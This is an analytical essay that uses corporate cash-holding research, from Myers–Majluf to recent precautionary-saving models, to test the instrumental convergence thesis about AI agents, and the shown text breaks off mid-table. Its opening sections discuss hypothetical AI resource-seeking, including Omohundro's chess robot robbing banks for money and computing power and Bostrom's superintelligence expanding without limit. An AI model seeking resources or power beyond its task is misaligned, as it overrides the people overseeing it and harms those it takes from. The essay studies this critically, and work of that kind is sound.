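# Do Goal-Directed Organisations Accumulate Flexible Resources? Evidence from Corporate Cash and What It Suggests about AI Agents

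## The claim about resources and why firms can test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an intermediate, or instrumental, goal because it helps achieve the final one. The thesis developed in writing on artificial intelligence, where, if true, it would let people predict something about a machine without knowing its final goal. But it concerns agents in general, and companies are agents of a sort, since they have aims and make plans. Accountants also record every year what companies own. Cash is the most flexible of these assets because a firm can quickly turn it into wages, machinery or shares in a rival. Corporate cash is therefore a natural place to test whether goal-directed agents tend to accumulate flexible resources.

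No published study appears to use corporate cash data to test instrumental convergence. Finance economists collected the data mostly to find out whether firms hold too much cash and whether managers waste it. Any conclusion about instrumental convergence is therefore an inference from their results rather than one of their findings, and it is only as sound as the comparison between companies and other agents, which is disputed.

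### Three claims inside one thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008, in a paper called *The Basic AI Drives* and a short conference talk based on it. The talk's transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), lists four basic resources: matter, space, time and free energy, which is energy still available to drive a process. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes the paper's central sentence on the subject: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also applies the argument to money, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. Omohundro argues that because the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, it will develop the subgoals of getting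 both, by robbing banks if nothing in its goals rules that out. Omohundro calls such subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, and concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His claim about resources is conditional. He expects a superintelligence without rivals to go on expanding more or less indefinitely, because self-replicating space probes would let it acquire each further unit of matter with very little effort. Agents without that technology may often find that it is not worth spending present resources to get more, and the same may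 hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. Companies are in that position. Bostrom illustrates in a footnote how much the claim depends on what an agent must give up. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might still acquire resources for ever, to count the paperclips again and again, provided that it gave up nothing to acquire them and had nothing better to do.

Bostrom's wording combines a claim about what is useful with one about what agents will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the two and adds a third. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which arguments for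 existential risk depend on, is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but this does not imply that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does hope to be paid every month, and most people pursue money in that way. Few do so at great expense to others, and almost nobody seeks control of the world.

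An agent may also pass up a useful strategy because a better one is available, even if the agent has a single goal and no scruples. In Arbital's example, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco is a way of getting there, but a traveller who can buy the same seat for $400 will not do it. So showing that a strategy is better than doing nothing does not show that an agent will pursue it. "Acquire resources" is so broad that a better alternative seems unlikely, while "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is narrow enough that something else is probably better. Accumulating cash falls in between. A firm with a spare million dollars can leave it in the bank or buy a warehouse or a patent, which are also resources. A low cash balance is therefore no sign that a firm has stopped pursuing resources, since it may have turned flexible resources into specialised ones.

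Each of Thorstad's claims therefore needs a different kind of evidence. To test whether resources help, we have to compare outcomes between agents that differ in their resources and in little else. To test whether agents pursue resources, we have to find out whether they gather them on purpose and give something up to do so. The catastrophic claim is about how far agents go in this pursuit and at whose expense. We can learn little about the second claim from a strong result on the first, and even less about the third. Because the thesis is about what agents do by default, not what every agent does, a few firms with no cash would not refute it.

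Some writers who accept the thesis expect modest predictions from it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, one of several formal treatments, Tarsney (2025) concluded that the claim about power contains some truth but may have limited predictive use, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its final goals. The ranking becomes more informative for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A firm choosing between a larger bank balance and a new factory is nowhere near such power, and its options look much like those that cannot be ranked without knowing its goals.

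### Cash as a measure of a flexible resource

A balance sheet lists what a firm owns, its assets, against the two sources that paid for them: debt, which the firm owes to lenders, and equity, which is the owners' share. In this field, "cash" includes short-term investments that the firm can sell almost at once. The cash ratio is cash and short-term investments divided by total assets, though the denominator varies between studies. *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings* (Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues, 1999) divides by non-cash assets instead. That paper studied listed American firms from 1971 to 1994 and shaped much later work. A firm with $20 million in cash and $80 million in other assets has a cash ratio of 20% by the first definition and 25% by the paper's.

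Opler and colleagues report that the companies in the S&P 500 index held $716 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of their 1994 financial years, with Ford alone holding $13.8 billion. Their paper opens with a dispute over Chrysler's cash. In February 1996 Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, made a truce with the investor Kirk Kerkorian, who had been trying to take the company over. Chrysler agreed to return to its shareholders any liquid assets beyond $7.5 billion. That may or may not have been the right figure for Chrysler. Economists would call the right figure the target level, meaning the amount of cash beyond which another dollar costs the firm's owners more than it is worth to them.

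Cash has two advantages as a measure of flexible resources. A firm can use it for almost any purpose with little loss in the exchange, whereas a half-used blast furnace has only one purpose and is hard to sell quickly at a good price. Cash is also easier to compare across firms than machinery is, because a dollar is the same whether a steelmaker or a software company holds it.

The cash ratio also leaves out other flexible resources, and access to them, until the firm draws on them. An unused credit line, which is a bank's promise to lend up to a limit, can pay for the same things as cash, although Opler and colleagues warn that banks may cancel such lines when the firm most needs the money. A firm with little debt can borrow, one with several businesses can sell one of them, and one that pays dividends can cut them. Corporate cash figures also contain no direct information about computing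 power, which is the obvious omission for AI agents. Omohundro's chess robot seeks computing power alongside money, and it can serve any task that runs on a computer.

Cash is a stock, the amount a firm holds on a given day. Much of the argument about managers concerns a flow, free cash flow, which has two easily confused meanings. In company reports it usually means cash from operations minus spending on buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. Vernimmen's *Definition for : Free cash flow*, a corporate finance glossary, also adds the proceeds from selling such assets. The economist Michael Jensen, who brought the term into the debate about managers in 1986, meant the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs.

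The two can differ widely. Suppose a firm's operations bring in $100 million and it spends $60 million on equipment. Its reported free cash flow is $40 million. If it also has good projects waiting that would use up the remaining $40 million, it has no free cash flow in Jensen's sense. If instead $30 million of the equipment spending went on projects that lose value, and no good projects are waiting, its free cash flow in Jensen's sense is $70 million. Anyone can compute the reported figure from the accounts, but researchers have to approximate Jensen's because it requires a judgement about which projects are worth doing. *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis* (1991), for example, used Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, to separate firms with good investment opportunities from firms without them.

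### Why usefulness does not predict hoarding

In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, under idealised conditions, how a firm finances itself does not change its value. The same reasoning applies to cash. In a perfect capital market, a firm whose income unexpectedly falls short can raise whatever it needs to keep operating and investing, at no extra cost. Holding cash also costs nothing, because investors do not accept a lower return on assets they can sell quickly.

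If a firm has $100 million of factories and $40 million of debt, the owners' share is $60 million. If it then borrows another $10 million and leaves the money in the bank, it has $110 million of assets and $50 million of debt, so the owners' share is still $60 million. Net debt, which is debt minus cash, stays at $40 million, while the ratio of cash to assets rises from zero to about 9%. Cash in this world is equivalent to negative debt, so no amount of it is better than any other.

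A firm in this world needs resources as much as any real firm does, but it has no reason to gather them in advance, because being able to get them is as good as having them. So we cannot predict that anyone will accumulate cash from its usefulness for nearly every goal by itself. We also need to know that getting the resource later will be more expensive or less certain than getting it now, and that keeping it in the meantime does not cost more than this advantage is worth. Informal statements of instrumental convergence often leave both out, though Bostrom's conditions about cheap acquisition come close.

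In real markets, raising money and holding cash are both costly. Opler and colleagues suppose that raising outside money carries a fixed charge plus a charge proportional to the sum. The fixed charge alone gives a firm reason to raise money infrequently and keep a buffer in between. But liquid assets earn less because they are liquid, and governments tax the interest twice, once as the firm's income and again when it reaches shareholders. Each additional dollar of cash does less than the one before to prevent a shortage, while the cost of holding it stays about the same. On this account, a firm run for its owners will accumulate cash up to a target level, where the next dollar is not worth holding, and then stop. *Cash Holdings* (Bianco, 2025), a recent review of the field, covers precaution, taxes, and conflicts of interest such as those between managers and owners.

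Cash can also build up without anyone intending it. According to the financing hierarchy, or pecking order, view, firms spend their own money first, borrow second and issue shares last, because outside investors know less than managers and will pay too little for the shares. Cash then rises when profits exceed investment and falls when they do not, without managers aiming for any particular level. A growing cash balance may therefore not reflect a goal of accumulating cash. Opler and colleagues point out that a firm that behaved this way for long enough would end up with more cash than its owners should want, provided that holding cash costs something.

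### What firm data could show

We can test the claim that resources help by comparing similar firms that enter a bad year with different amounts of cash. If the firms with more cash keep investing while the others abandon good projects, cash helped. If both groups do equally well, the perfect-market benchmark is close enough to the truth, and the claim fails for stored cash, even though money is useful to spend. A simple correlation between cash and success can't test the claim, because successful firms have more cash left over.

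The evidence would support Goal Pursuit if firms in unrelated industries deliberately built up cash when their income was uncertain or outside money was expensive, accepted the lower return, and rebuilt the reserve after drawing it down. It would count against the claim if cash merely followed last year's profits, or if firms that struggle to borrow held no more than firms that borrow easily. If firms with good credit held very little, that would contradict a blanket prediction that agents hoard flexible resources, but it is what the cost-based version of the claim implies. That version seems the only one worth defending after Modigliani and Miller.

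Even when a firm saves cash deliberately, the saving may serve its managers' own goals rather than its owners'. Opler and colleagues argue that managers like cash more than owners do because it makes the firm safer and gives managers more discretion.

Corporate cash holdings provide very little evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If firms accumulated cash without limit, regardless of the harm to their owners and everyone else, that would be some evidence of a dangerous appetite for resources. Firms that settle at a target level are some evidence against such an appetite, at least in agents for which holding resources has downsides. But keeping money in a bank doesn't disempower anyone, and firms act under the scrutiny of courts, competitors and shareholders. Chrysler, for example, agreed to a limit after a fight with the investor Kirk Kerkorian. Cash holdings don't show what an agent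 would do without that kind of opposition, and Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition is about such an agent.

The main limit of the test is that firms share a broadly similar final goal. Bostrom's wording covers a wide range of situations and final goals, but firms vary widely only in their situations. A shipping line and a drug company face different risks, own different things and plan over different horizons, but both exist, broadly, to make money for their owners. If both save cash, the common cause could be that shared goal. A firm still needs an instrumental reason to keep cash, even though its goal is measured in money, because a dollar paid out to shareholders serves the owners as well as a dollar kept. This reduces the worry that firms hold cash as an end in itself. Similar saving by profit-seeking firms is therefore evidence of convergence across circumstances. Testing convergence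 across final goals, the more distinctive half of the thesis, requires organisations with different goals, such as universities, charities and governments.

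## Saving against a cash shortfall when outside finance is costly

Firms in a perfect capital market have no reason to store cash. Economists who study precautionary saving therefore assume that external finance is costly, meaning a dollar from outsiders costs the firm more than a dollar of its own. If they also assume that holding cash is costly, they can calculate the firm's target level of cash.

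### Why outside money costs more than the firm's own

Outside finance is costly partly because of fees. A listed firm that sells new shares pays lawyers, auditors and an investment bank that finds buyers. Bolton, Chen and Wang (2011), in *A Unified Theory of Tobin's q, Corporate Investment, Financing, and Risk Management*, cite an estimate that for firms already listed such costs average 9% of the money raised, and for firms selling shares to the public for the first time, 15.1%. In a traditional offering, the bank also takes the firm's managers on a tour of investors, known as a roadshow. Since about 2009, many American firms have skipped the roadshow and sold the shares soon after announcing the sale, often within 24 hours. Calomiris, Izhakian and Zender (2019) point out in *Underwriter Reputation, Issuer-Underwriter Matching, and SEO Performance* that this saves money but gives buyers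 less time to learn about what they are buying.

Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*, showed that outside money can be expensive even if nobody charges a fee. Managers know more than investors about what their firm is worth. If they act for the existing shareholders, they will avoid selling shares for less than the shares are worth and will gladly sell them for more. Investors understand this, so they take a share sale as bad news and offer a lower price.

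In their example, a firm's existing business is worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability, and only the managers know which. The firm also has a project that costs 100. It would add 20 to the firm's value if the business is worth 150, and 10 if the business is worth 50. The firm has no cash, so it must raise 100 by selling new shares to fund the project.

Suppose investors expect the firm to sell shares in either case. They will value the old shares at 115, the average of 170 and 60, and the old shareholders will keep 115/215 of the firm. If the business is really worth 150, the whole firm is worth 270 after the sale and the old shareholders' part is worth about 144, less than the 150 they would have had if the firm had done nothing. So the managers of a good firm give up the project, and only the managers of a bad firm sell shares. Investors anticipate this and value the old shares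 of any firm that sells at 60. The old shareholders end up with either 150 or 60, an average of 105, when they would have averaged 115 if the firm had taken the project in both cases.

With 100 already in the bank, the firm would take the project in both cases. Myers and Majluf conclude that the deposit is worth 10 to the shareholders before anyone knows how good the business is. They call such reserves financial slack, which also includes the ability to borrow without any risk of default.

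The result does not hold when the project is valuable enough. If it would add 100 to the good firm instead of 20, the firm's managers sell shares anyway. The result also requires existing shareholders to be passive. If they buy and sell in response to what the firm does, slack makes no difference to investment. Myers and Majluf found no compelling theoretical reason to prefer the assumption of passive shareholders. They favoured it because it explains why share prices fall, on average, when firms announce share issues, and why debt issues have less effect.

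Estimates of that fall in share prices vary. Bolton and colleagues cite an early study in which prices fell by 3%, a loss equal to 31% of the money raised. *Wealth Effects of Seasoned Equity Offerings* (2018), a meta-analysis of 199 studies, puts the average fall at about 1%. Because the fall applies to the whole firm, even 1% can be large compared with the sum raised. If the new issue is a tenth of the size of the existing equity, shareholders lose about 10% of what the firm raises. Some of that loss would have happened anyway, because bad news tends to get out whether or not a firm sells shares. Fees and investors' suspicion together could plausibly cost a firm anything from a few per cent of the sum raised to a quarter or more.

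### An illustration: a firm with 100 to spare

A hypothetical firm has 100 in spare cash today, and its managers act for its owners. Next year it can invest 60 in a project and get back 80. Its income next year, before the project, will be either 100 or 20 with equal chance. Outside finance costs 25% of the sum raised. Holding cash until next year costs the owners 2% of the amount held, because the firm earns less on it than they could. There is no other discounting.

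If income is 100, the firm can pay for the project itself. If income is 20, the firm is 40 short. Raising 40 from outsiders costs 10, which is less than the project's gain of 20, so the firm would still go ahead. Each unit of cash kept from this year, up to 40, replaces a unit of outside money when income is low and saves 0.25. Low income has a 50% chance, so the expected saving per unit is 0.125, against a holding cost of 0.02. A forty-first unit would still cost 0.02 to hold but would save nothing, because the first 40 already cover the shortfall.

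| Cash kept | Holding cost | Expected cost of outside finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

So the firm keeps 40 and pays out 60. If outside finance were free, a stored unit would save nothing and still cost 0.02, so the firm would keep nothing. It would also keep nothing if outside finance cost 25% but income were certain to be 60, the same as its average before, because it could always pay for the project out of income. The firm saves because it might have a bad year and outside finance would then be costly.

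Saving can be worthwhile even if the chance of a bad year is below 50%. A unit of cash is worth keeping if the chance of needing it, times 25%, is more than 2%, so the chance must be above 8%. The same rule applies to firms with a wider range of possible incomes. If income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120, the worst possible shortfall is 60, but the firm would keep only about 50 because the chance of needing more is too small to justify the holding cost. This leaves the firm with a roughly 8% risk of needing outside finance.

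Ferreira, Haber and Lee (2025) proved a similar result in *The Inefficient Corporate Cash Buffer and the Nonlinear Business Cycle*. Their two-period model also assumes that income is either high or low with equal probability. As issuing shares gets more expensive, the best amount of cash rises or stays the same, but never passes a ceiling they call a satiation point. Similarly, raising the cost of outside finance from 25% to 40% in the illustration leaves the firm's reserve at 40.

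A limit on cash that suits a firm's owners may still be too high for everyone else. Ferreira and colleagues calculate that households in their model would be best off if firms held no cash, because cash earns less than other assets and firms ignore the effect on household wealth. At least in the two-period version, this result depends on the assumption that the cost of issuing shares goes straight back to households, so avoiding it brings society no gain.

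### A firm that faces the choice every year

The invented firm only had to get through one year. A firm that carries on can use this year's leftover cash in the next, so the value of a dollar today depends on how much cash it expects to have later. Bolton and colleagues solved this problem for a firm that owns physical capital and earns an average of 18% a year on it, with random good and bad stretches. The firm can sell shares at any time, for a fixed charge of 1% of its capital plus 6% of the sum raised. Its cash earns one percentage point less than the owners could get elsewhere. Its investment opportunities never change, so it only has reason to act differently when its cash position changes.

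Let w be the firm's cash per dollar of capital, and p the value of the whole firm per dollar of capital, which depends on w. The slope p′ is the marginal value of cash, or how much the firm's value rises when it gets one more dollar. Whenever the firm is neither paying out money nor raising it, this equation holds:

r·p = (i − δ)·(p − w·p′) + [(r − λ)·w + μ − i − g(i)]·p′ + ½·σ²·p″

The left side of the equation is the return the owners require, the interest rate r times the value of the firm. The right side is the sum of the sources of that return, and the managers choose the rate of investment i that makes this sum as large as possible.

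- **Growth of capital, (i − δ)·(p − w·p′).** Capital grows by investment minus depreciation, δ. An extra unit of capital is worth p − w·p′. The subtraction is there because more capital spreads the same cash more thinly.
- **Expected saving, [(r − λ)·w + μ − i − g(i)]·p′.** The bracket is the cash the firm expects to add: interest after the holding cost λ, plus average profit μ, minus investment and the adjustment cost g(i) of fitting new capital in. Multiplying by p′ turns this cash into value.
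- **Uncertainty, ½·σ²·p″.** The volatility of profit is σ, and p″ is the rate at which the marginal value of cash changes as cash builds up. It is negative, because the next dollar matters less to a firm that already has plenty. Losing a dollar therefore hurts the firm more than gaining one helps, and the whole term is a deduction.

The uncertainty term gives the firm a precautionary motive to hold cash, because future income may fall short of future needs. The firm therefore acts as if it disliked risk, even risks that its owners could diversify away by holding shares in many companies.

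Bolton and colleagues complete the solution by working out the levels of w at which the firm pays out cash and raises it. The firm pays out at the level where p′ has fallen to 1, which means a dollar is worth the same inside the firm as in the owners' hands. This level is the payout boundary, and the firm pays its owners any cash above it. The boundary is the model's version of the target level. It acts as a ceiling, and the firm's cash rises and falls below it with profits.

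The firm sells shares only when its cash reaches zero, which is the refinancing boundary. Selling earlier would bring the issuing costs forward and leave the proceeds earning a poor return. The firm then raises a large sum at once, because it has to pay the fixed charge however little it raises. *Liquidity Management with Decreasing-returns-to-scale and Secured Credit Line* (Pierre, Villeneuve and Warin, 2014) finds that a firm with a secured bank credit line should also use up its cash before drawing on the line.

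Waiting until cash runs out to raise more may not be the best policy when the cost of outside finance changes over time. In *Market Timing, Investment, and Risk Management* (2013), Bolton, Chen and Wang model a firm whose financing conditions vary, and it sells shares in good times before it needs the money. In *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon* (2026), Xu, Xu and Zhang prove that a firm will raise money before its reserves run out only if the cost of doing so is not falling. Even a rising cost may not be enough to make raising money early worthwhile.

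With the numbers above, Bolton and colleagues' firm starts paying out when its cash reaches 19% of its capital. When its cash runs out, another dollar would be worth about $1.70 to it, and it sells enough shares to bring its cash back up to 6%. Without the fixed charge, it starts paying out at 14%. They also tried a much harsher case, in which the firm can't raise money at all and must close when its cash runs out. When its cash is nearly gone, this firm values another dollar at up to $30 and sells off its capital at a rate of more than 60% a year. Yet even this firm accumulates cash only up to 22% of its capital, because a few bad months are very unlikely to use up such a reserve.

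In the version with refinancing, simulated firms spend most of their time close to the payout boundary. Their cash averages 15.9% of capital, and an extra dollar of cash is worth $1.006 on average. Although that is barely more than a dollar, costly finance reduces investment by about a third. Firms invest an average of 10.4% of their capital a year, compared with 15.1% if outside finance were free, because they want to avoid running low on cash, when each extra dollar is worth much more.

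Riddick and Whited (2009), in *The Corporate Propensity to Save*, built a model in which tax takes the place of the general holding cost. The firm pays tax on the interest it earns, so a saved dollar grows more slowly inside it than the owners' discount rate requires. In the 2007 working paper by Riddick and Whited, a firm that saves the right amount satisfies this condition, where τ is the tax rate:

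1 + cost of raising one more dollar today = [(1 + r(1 − τ)) / (1 + r)] × expected value of (1 + cost of raising one more dollar next year)

If outside finance is free, both costs are zero. The left side is then 1 and the right side is less than 1, so each saved dollar loses money and the firm saves nothing. With an interest rate of 4% and a tax rate of, say, 35%, the fraction is about 0.987, so a saved dollar loses about 1.3 cents over the year. A firm that isn't raising money today should keep saving until the next dollar cuts next year's expected issuing costs by only about 1.3 cents. The same comparison, 0.125 against 0.02, limits saving in the illustration.

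Unlike Bolton and colleagues, Riddick and Whited let the firm's productivity change from year to year, and good or bad productivity tends to last. In a year of high productivity the firm earns more, but its machines are also more valuable and will probably stay that way for a while. It therefore moves money out of the bank and into machines. Among firms with the same Tobin's q, those with higher cash flow save less. When firms are compared whatever their q, saving and cash flow are weakly and positively related in most of their simulations.

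This makes deliberate saving harder to recognise. A firm that doesn't save in its best years may still be managing its reserve carefully, and one that saves in weak years may be preparing for its next good opportunity. The level of cash is easier to interpret. In the simulations, firms hold more cash when their income is more uncertain and when the fixed cost of issuing shares is higher. They also hold more when investment comes in large, infrequent lumps, because that is when they are most likely to need outside finance.

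### Why costly finance alone does not produce realistic cash levels

Riddick and Whited said openly that they were not trying to explain why firms hold as much cash as they do. Models like theirs have trouble with this. The average listed American firm held 22.7% of its assets in cash in 2024, according to Chen, Giroud and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Corporate Savings*, while standard models predict very little. Economists call the gap the cash puzzle. Chen and colleagues trace it to the timing of uncertainty, and argue that a model needs three ingredients together to produce realistic cash holdings:

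- **Costly external finance.** In their model the firm pays a fixed charge of about 1% of its capital whenever it issues shares, plus 9% of the sum raised.
- **Persistent productivity shocks.** These change how productive the firm is, and they fade slowly: about 68% of a shock is still there a year later.
- **Same-period shocks.** These make income in the current period unpredictable, even for a firm that knows exactly how productive it is. They do not carry over into the next period.

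Neng Wang, who worked on both this model and the one by Bolton and colleagues, explains same-period shocks in *Professor Wang Neng's New Research Explains Why Companies Hold So Much Cash* (2025), published by CKGSB, the Beijing business school where he teaches. A firm invests at the start of the year and gets a random return at the end, whereas in the standard models the return over one period is known in advance.

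In the standard models, a firm learns at the start of the year how productive it is, and from this it can calculate exactly how much it will earn. It then chooses how much to invest, so it can pick an amount that its income will cover. If productivity drops next year, the firm will earn less, but it will also want to invest less. Its income and its needs move together, which protects it about as well as a cash reserve would. Outside finance may be very expensive, but the firm almost never needs it.

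This arrangement no longer works when there are same-period shocks. The firm still knows its productivity when it chooses its investment, but it commits the money before it learns whether its income will be above or below what it expected. If income is too low, the firm runs short of cash. Next year's cash balance is now uncertain as well, so the firm has a reason to hold a reserve before the year begins.

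Chen and colleagues fitted the model to American listed firms from 2010 to 2021, whose cash averaged 20.98% of total assets. The full model gave 20.53%. When they removed the same-period shocks and refitted the remaining parameters, the model gave 0.00%, and the firm's investment and value were indistinguishable from those of a firm with free outside finance.

The close match in the full model is weak evidence by itself, because four of the model's parameters were chosen to reproduce four averages in the data, including the cash figure. The match is also slightly looser than it looks, because the model's ratio divides cash by capital, while the figure from the data divides it by total assets, which include the cash. A firm with 20.53 of cash for every 100 of capital holds about 17% of its total assets in cash. The drop to zero is much more informative, because it shows that costly finance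 and changing productivity can both be present at realistic strengths and still give a firm no reason to save.

If the firm faces both kinds of shock but outside finance is free, it can cover any shortfall by raising money, so it has no use for a reserve. If finance is costly and the firm faces same-period shocks but has constant productivity, the result is Bolton and colleagues' model, in which the firm does save. Chen and colleagues say that a model without persistent shocks cannot produce realistic cash holdings either, but their case here is weaker. Cash averaged 15.9% of capital in the earlier model, which is not obviously unrealistic. In their own model, changing the volatility of persistent shocks from 0.05 to 0.25 only moves average cash between about 19% and 23% of capital, whereas changing the volatility of same-period shocks can move it from zero to well over 30%. The persistent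 shocks seem mainly to make the firm's earnings and investment realistic, while the cash comes mostly from costly finance combined with unpredictable income.

There is little doubt that real firms face such shocks. Chen and colleagues cite a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in which 2,400 of the world's largest companies missed their quarterly earnings forecasts by at least 10% in more than 70% of cases.

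Even when the firm can borrow, it still saves only when there are same-period shocks, so the main result holds. Chen and colleagues added short-term debt of up to 20% of capital, at an interest rate 1.5 percentage points above the risk-free rate. The firm borrows when its cash runs out and issues shares only after it reaches the debt limit.

### Where saving stops, and what would remove the limit

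In all of these models, the firm stops saving at some point. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the firm always has a payout boundary and pays out any cash above it. The boundary is higher when the firm is more productive, because it has better uses for the money, and when issuing shares is more expensive.

By inference, the models support the cost-based version of instrumental convergence, but only for agents that also face some chance of running short. An agent whose income reliably covers its needs does best to store nothing, however expensive it would be to get more resources quickly.

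The most important assumption behind the limit on saving is that holding cash has a cost. In a footnote, Bolton and colleagues observe that if holding cash cost nothing, their firm would never pay any out. More cash would always slightly reduce the danger of a shortage. The invented firm with 100 to spare, however, can't have a shortfall larger than 40, so with no holding cost it would be indifferent about keeping anything above 40. Endless accumulation happens only if holding cash is free and losses have no upper limit, so that no reserve is ever completely safe.

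The holding cost could even be negative if the firm were better than its owners at finding investments. Bolton and colleagues note that the firm might then gain by raising money from outsiders just to invest it.

How much an agent accumulates also depends on what else it could do with the resource. The payout boundary is at a marginal value of 1 because a dollar paid out is worth a dollar to the owners. Managers who care less about the owners' dollar than about money under their own control would put the boundary higher. An agent with nobody to pay and no other use for the resource would keep accumulating until the benefit of the next unit no longer covered the cost of storing it. Bostrom's paperclip maker, which gives up nothing by acquiring more, is an extreme case. Timing can have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues show that a firm has a finite payout boundary only if the reward for paying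 out, after discounting, is not rising. While owners would gain more by waiting, the firm should keep all its cash.

Finally, Bolton and colleagues' model limits cash per dollar of capital but not the size of the firm, so a firm that doubles its capital also doubles the cash it will hold before paying out. With their figures, the firm invests 10.4% of its capital a year and loses 10.07% to depreciation, so it grows by about 0.3% a year. If outside finance were free, the same firm would grow by about 5% a year and hold no cash.

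## Hedging demand and the substitutes for cash

The firm with 100 to spare was certain to have a project next year, whether its income was high or low. In practice, the events that change a firm's income often change its opportunities too. Suppose the project, which costs 60 and returns 80, comes up only if income is 100. The firm can then pay for it out of income, so it keeps no cash. If the project comes up only when income is 20, the firm will be 40 short, so it keeps 40 in cash. The firm's cash holdings differ only because of whether the project comes up when income is high or low, since its uncertain income, 50% chance of a project and cost of outside finance are the same in both cases.

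If the project's arrival had nothing to do with income, the firm would need extra money one time in four. Each unit of cash would save an average of 0.0625, still more than the 0.02 it costs to hold, so the firm would again keep 40.

Hedging demand is a firm's demand for resources that will be available when it needs them and its income is low. The firm can meet this demand with cash or in several other ways.

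### Moving money between good and bad outcomes

Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), in *Risk Management*, argued that when outside money is costly, a firm gains from hedging that helps it have enough of its own money when attractive investments come up. They illustrated the argument for managers in *A Framework for Risk Management* (1994) with an invented drug company, Omega Drug, which makes about half its sales abroad. Omega wants to spend $200 million on research. Its cash flow will be $100 million if the dollar rises, $200 million if it is stable and $300 million if it falls, with equal probability. Omega can't borrow and doesn't want to sell shares.

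If the dollar rises, Omega can afford only half of its research and must forgo $100 million of projects that would have been worth $130 million in future cash flows. Omega can buy a currency derivative, a contract whose payoff depends on the exchange rate. The contract pays Omega $100 million if the dollar rises and costs it $100 million if the dollar falls, so on average it earns nothing. Omega still gains, because the money it receives funds research worth $130 million, while the money it pays out would have been left over. The dollar rises one time in three, so the $30 million gain averages $10 million. Unlike a deposit, which carries money into next year whatever happens, the contract moves money from the outcome in which the dollar falls to the one in which it rises.

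An oil company needs to hedge less, because when the oil price falls it earns less but drilling for more oil is also less attractive. Froot and colleagues' second invented firm, Omega Oil, has the same three possible cash flows as Omega Drug, but wants to invest 150, 200 or 250 depending on the oil price. It should hedge only about half as much as Omega Drug. If it hedged fully, it would have 200 in every case, which is 50 too little when the oil price is high and drilling is most profitable.

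It is hard to tell from a real firm's accounts which of these two it resembles. Froot and colleagues give the example of Caterpillar, the maker of earth-moving equipment. A strong dollar hurt its exports in the early 1980s, and its capital spending fell from $713 million to $229 million. Like Omega Drug, Caterpillar may have run short of money for good projects. But a manufacturer that is losing export sales also has less reason to build factories.

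### Cash and unused borrowing capacity

In a perfect capital market, cash is equivalent to negative debt, so a firm with money left over may as well repay a loan as put it in the bank. In *Is Cash Negative Debt?*, Acharya, Almeida and Campello (2006) showed that the two are not equivalent when a firm has limited access to outside money and uncertain income.

In their numerical example, a firm has 10 in cash and no debt. Its existing business will bring in 150 in a good state, which has a 90% chance, or 50 in a bad state. The firm may also get a project that returns 1.1 for every unit invested. The firm can promise lenders only 40% of its future cash flows, which limits how much it can borrow.

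If the firm waits to borrow until it knows which state it is in, it can invest 125 in the good state and about 54 in the bad one. It could instead borrow now by promising to repay 100, and put the money in the bank. Lenders pay 96.25 for that promise because they expect to get only 62.5 back in the bad state. Cash minus debt is 10 either way, but borrowing early lets the firm invest about 118 in the good state and 114 in the bad one.

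The firm has the cash in both states but repays its lenders in full only in the good one, so borrowing and keeping the money moves resources from good states to bad ones. Staying out of debt does the opposite, because a firm with unused borrowing capacity can borrow most when its prospects are good. The firm in the example gives up about 7 of investment in the good state to gain 60 in the bad state. This one-to-nine ratio matches the odds of the bad state against the good one because lenders price the debt fairly, so it doesn't matter that the bad state is unlikely. The firm should hold cash if the project is more likely to turn up in the bad state than in the good one, and should otherwise save its borrowing capacity. This result depends on lenders being unable to seize all of the firm's cash. If they could, cash would be negative debt again.

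To test this, Acharya and colleagues used 20,146 yearly observations of American manufacturers from 1971 to 2001. They measured each firm's hedging needs, meaning how far its opportunities come when its cash flow is low, by correlating its cash flow with the median research spending in its industry. They could not use the firm's own investment, because a firm that struggles to raise money invests less whenever cash is short, even if its opportunities are excellent. They counted a correlation below −0.2 as high hedging needs and one above 0.2 as low. They then repeated the test using the industry's sales growth over the next three years instead.

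They also divided firms into financially constrained ones, for which outside money is expensive or unavailable, and unconstrained ones. They made this division in four separate ways: by how much the firm paid out to shareholders, by its size, by whether its bonds were rated, and by whether its short-term debt was rated. The table gives the range across the four methods, using the research-based measure of hedging needs. Each figure is the change associated with an extra dollar of cash flow, measured after taxes, interest, dividends and an allowance for replacing worn-out equipment.

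| Firms | Change in cash | Change in debt |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, high hedging needs | up 19 to 26 cents | up 6 to 15 cents |
| Constrained, low hedging needs | up 5 to 10 cents | down 8 to 28 cents |
| Unconstrained, high hedging needs | down 2 to up 11 cents | down 17 to 47 cents |
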